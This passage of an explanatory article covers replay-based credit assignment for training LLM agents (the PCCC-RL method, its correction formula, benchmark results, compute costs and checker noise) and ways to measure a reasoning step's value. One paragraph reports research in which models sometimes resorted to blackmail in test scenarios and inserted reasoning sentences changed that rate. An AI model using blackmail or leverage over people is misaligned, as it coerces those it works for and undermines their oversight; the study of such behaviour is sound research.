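4. For each selected action, it restores the saved state twice. One branch takes the original action, the other takes an alternative, and the frozen policy finishes both.
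5. The difference between the two final scores corrects the prediction, and the trainer updates the agent.

The saved state includes things the agent never sees, such as the tools' internal counters. Meng and colleagues checked almost 40,000 restorations and found no mismatches in the fields they examined.

The correction formula is

credit = d + (S/q) · (D − d),

where d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of replay, D is the difference between the two final scores, and S is 1 if the trainer replays the action and 0 if it doesn't. Take a verification step with a predicted credit of 0.2 and a true credit of 0.5, which the trainer replays with a probability of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of the possible replays favour the original action and the other half end in a tie:

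| What happens | Probability | Estimated credit |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 75% | 0.2 |
| Only the original branch succeeds (D = 1) | 12.5% | 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 |
| Both branches get the same score (D = 0) | 12.5% | 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6 |

The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 3.4 − 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct even though the prediction was too low. But none of the individual estimates is close to 0.5, and one is 3.4 even though the quantity can't exceed 1. Better predictions would remove only part of this noise, because the two branches also vary by chance.

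The trainer is more likely to replay an action when the prediction is uncertain, when an error would affect the update most, and when the replay takes little compute. The probability of replaying an action never falls below 5%, and at that minimum each correction is multiplied by 20. Even with this floor, the 1% of decisions with the largest influence carried about 26% of the total weight in the update.

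### Why the alternative must not depend on the action

PCCC-RL draws each alternative using only what happened before the decision. The software that proposes it has no access to the action the agent chose or how the attempt ended.

Without this rule, the software could make its alternative by rewording the agent's own remark. A replay would then compare one good criticism with another, or one false alarm with another. Even if the comparison were accurate, good criticisms and false alarms would both get about zero credit, so the agent would have no reason to prefer good criticisms. A reference that depends only on the history avoids this, and subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, just as subtracting the first attempt's score did in SCoRe. When Meng and colleagues let the alternative depend on the action, joint exact match on the MuSiQue question set fell by 1.50 points.

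### Accuracy against known credit

To check the estimates, the researchers built a small artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, where they could calculate the exact credit by listing every possible future. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.1160. Correcting it with selective replays reduced the error to 0.0666. Replaying every decision with equal probability did slightly better, at 0.0649, but selective replay gave a more accurate overall update.

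The 0.0666 is the error after averaging 256 separate rounds of replay for each decision. If the errors are independent, a single round would have an error about 16 times as large, or 1.07, while the true credits have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The method can therefore recover a decision's credit with enough repetition, but the estimate the agent trains on is very noisy.

A training update combines many decisions, so some of the noise cancels. In updates based on all 2,000 decisions, the relative squared error fell from 0.098 with the predictor alone to 0.068 with PCCC-RL. A variant without the full correction had an even lower error, 0.056, despite being biased.

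### Effects on the agent's answers

For the main experiments, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with each method, and counted the replays towards a common limit of 100 million generated tokens:

| Joint exact match (%) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.30 | 29.50 |
| Outcome reward with cost limits, no replay | 51.83 | 31.03 |
| Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.52 | 32.96 |
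| C3, a simpler replay method | 55.82 | 35.93 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.71 | 36.82 |

PCCC-RL beat the baseline with the same replay access by 4.19 points on HotpotQA and 3.86 on MuSiQue, and it was ahead in all eight pairs of runs on both. C3, which compares the results of alternative actions directly, came within 0.89 points of PCCC-RL on each and was slightly ahead on a third question set. Most of the benefit over training without replay may therefore come from replaying decisions rather than from the correction formula.

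A stricter test also leaves the formula's contribution uncertain. The researchers started from the same model and replay records and ran one update with each rule. PCCC-RL gained 0.12 points more than the baseline on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.41) and 0.36 points more on MuSiQue (−0.09 to 0.79). Both intervals include zero. The full training runs differ much more clearly, but after the first update the two agents no longer learn from the same attempts.

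Shuffling the measured credits among actions of the same type made the gain from one update fall from 0.57 points to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.53 to 0.16 on MuSiQue. This suggests that it matters which action gets the credit, although gains this small vary a lot between runs.

The closest result to reflection comes from replacing replay-based credit with the ordinary outcome advantage for one type of action at a time. On MuSiQue, joint exact match fell by 1.10 points when this was done for verification, 1.18 for searching, 0.68 for reading and 0.69 for final answers. The 1.10 points measure the benefit of crediting verification more precisely, not its total contribution, since the agent could still verify claims and still got some credit for it. The published spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.75 points if the runs were independent, so the drop is suggestive but not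 conclusive.

The four drops add up to 3.65 points, but PCCC-RL beat training without replay by 5.80. Removing one part at a time can miss what several parts do together, as with the two doubts that each made the other unnecessary. Noise could also explain much of the gap.

Verification also differs from the reflections in Zhu's experiments because it calls a tool that checks a claim against the text, so its credit includes the value of the tool's answer. The researchers did not measure the credit of a comment that brings in no new information.

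### Cost, irreversible actions and faulty checkers

With the same amount of ordinary training data, PCCC-RL used 2.03 times as much computation as training on outcomes. Selective replay didn't always make the best use of the extra computation. At the largest computing budget that all the methods reached on MuSiQue, PCCC-RL scored 36.8%, compared with 37.6% for C3 and 39.5% for replaying all decisions with equal probability, though the results varied widely between runs.

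Measuring a single reflection's effect precisely would take far more continuations. A researcher would need about 385 with the reflection and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it raises success from 40% to 50%. Training can use fewer because it accepts noisy estimates for thousands of decisions, but a noisy estimate isn't enough to tell whether one particular reflection helped.

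Replay also requires actions that the software can undo. A database agent that only reads is an easy case because its queries don't change the database. An agent that has sent an email or paid an invoice can't return to the moment before. Meng and colleagues write that such actions, and live services whose contents change, need isolation or an emulator that behaves the same way every time. With an emulator, the measured credit depends on how closely it matches the real service.

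Both branches also rely on the same checker. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the checker's labels during training, PCCC-RL's score on MuSiQue fell from 36.82% to 34.95%. With 20% corrupted, it fell to 30.21%, almost the same as the 30.09% for the baseline with equal replay access. Two thirds of the corrupted labels were false positives. More replays can reduce random noise, but they can't correct for a checker that consistently scores the wrong branch higher.

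### What would the agent have written instead?

SPRO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, measures the value of a reasoning step by removing it and checking how far the chance of a correct answer falls. Deleting a reflection to measure its value could give a misleading result for Zhu's agents. They write a reflection after every query, so a transcript without one is unlike anything they saw in training. If they do worse after the deletion, the unfamiliar format may be the cause.

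Unnatural edits can also hide a real effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted into the models' reasoning sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts usually changed the blackmail rate very little. The effects were much larger when the model itself had generated a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, and in some cases these sentences eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit their reasoning.

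An agent can also restate a deleted idea. If the trainer removes "a customer may appear twice", the agent may make the same point two lines later and succeed anyway. The deleted sentence then gets almost no credit, even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling the reasoning until the idea no longer reappeared, and measured the result only in those continuations. This estimates the value of having the idea at all, which can be much greater than the value of stating it at one point. However, continuations that never mention an obvious idea may be unusual in other ways.

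*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a reasoning step with an incompatible one and lets the model continue. On ten questions, the steps' average score for necessity and sufficiency was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers pruned the dispensable steps. But an incompatible step can itself do harm. Replacing "a customer may appear twice" with "every customer appears once" could mislead an agent that would have managed well with no remark.

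Alternatives that the agent generates avoid these unnatural texts, but they change what the credit measures. If the agent nearly always notices the repeat customers, an accurate reflection is about as good as its usual alternative and gets almost no credit, even if the agent depends heavily on reflecting. Measuring the value of reflecting at all requires an agent that sometimes skips the step. A trainer could mix attempts with and without reflection during training, so that the agent is familiar with both, and then replay the same decision each way.
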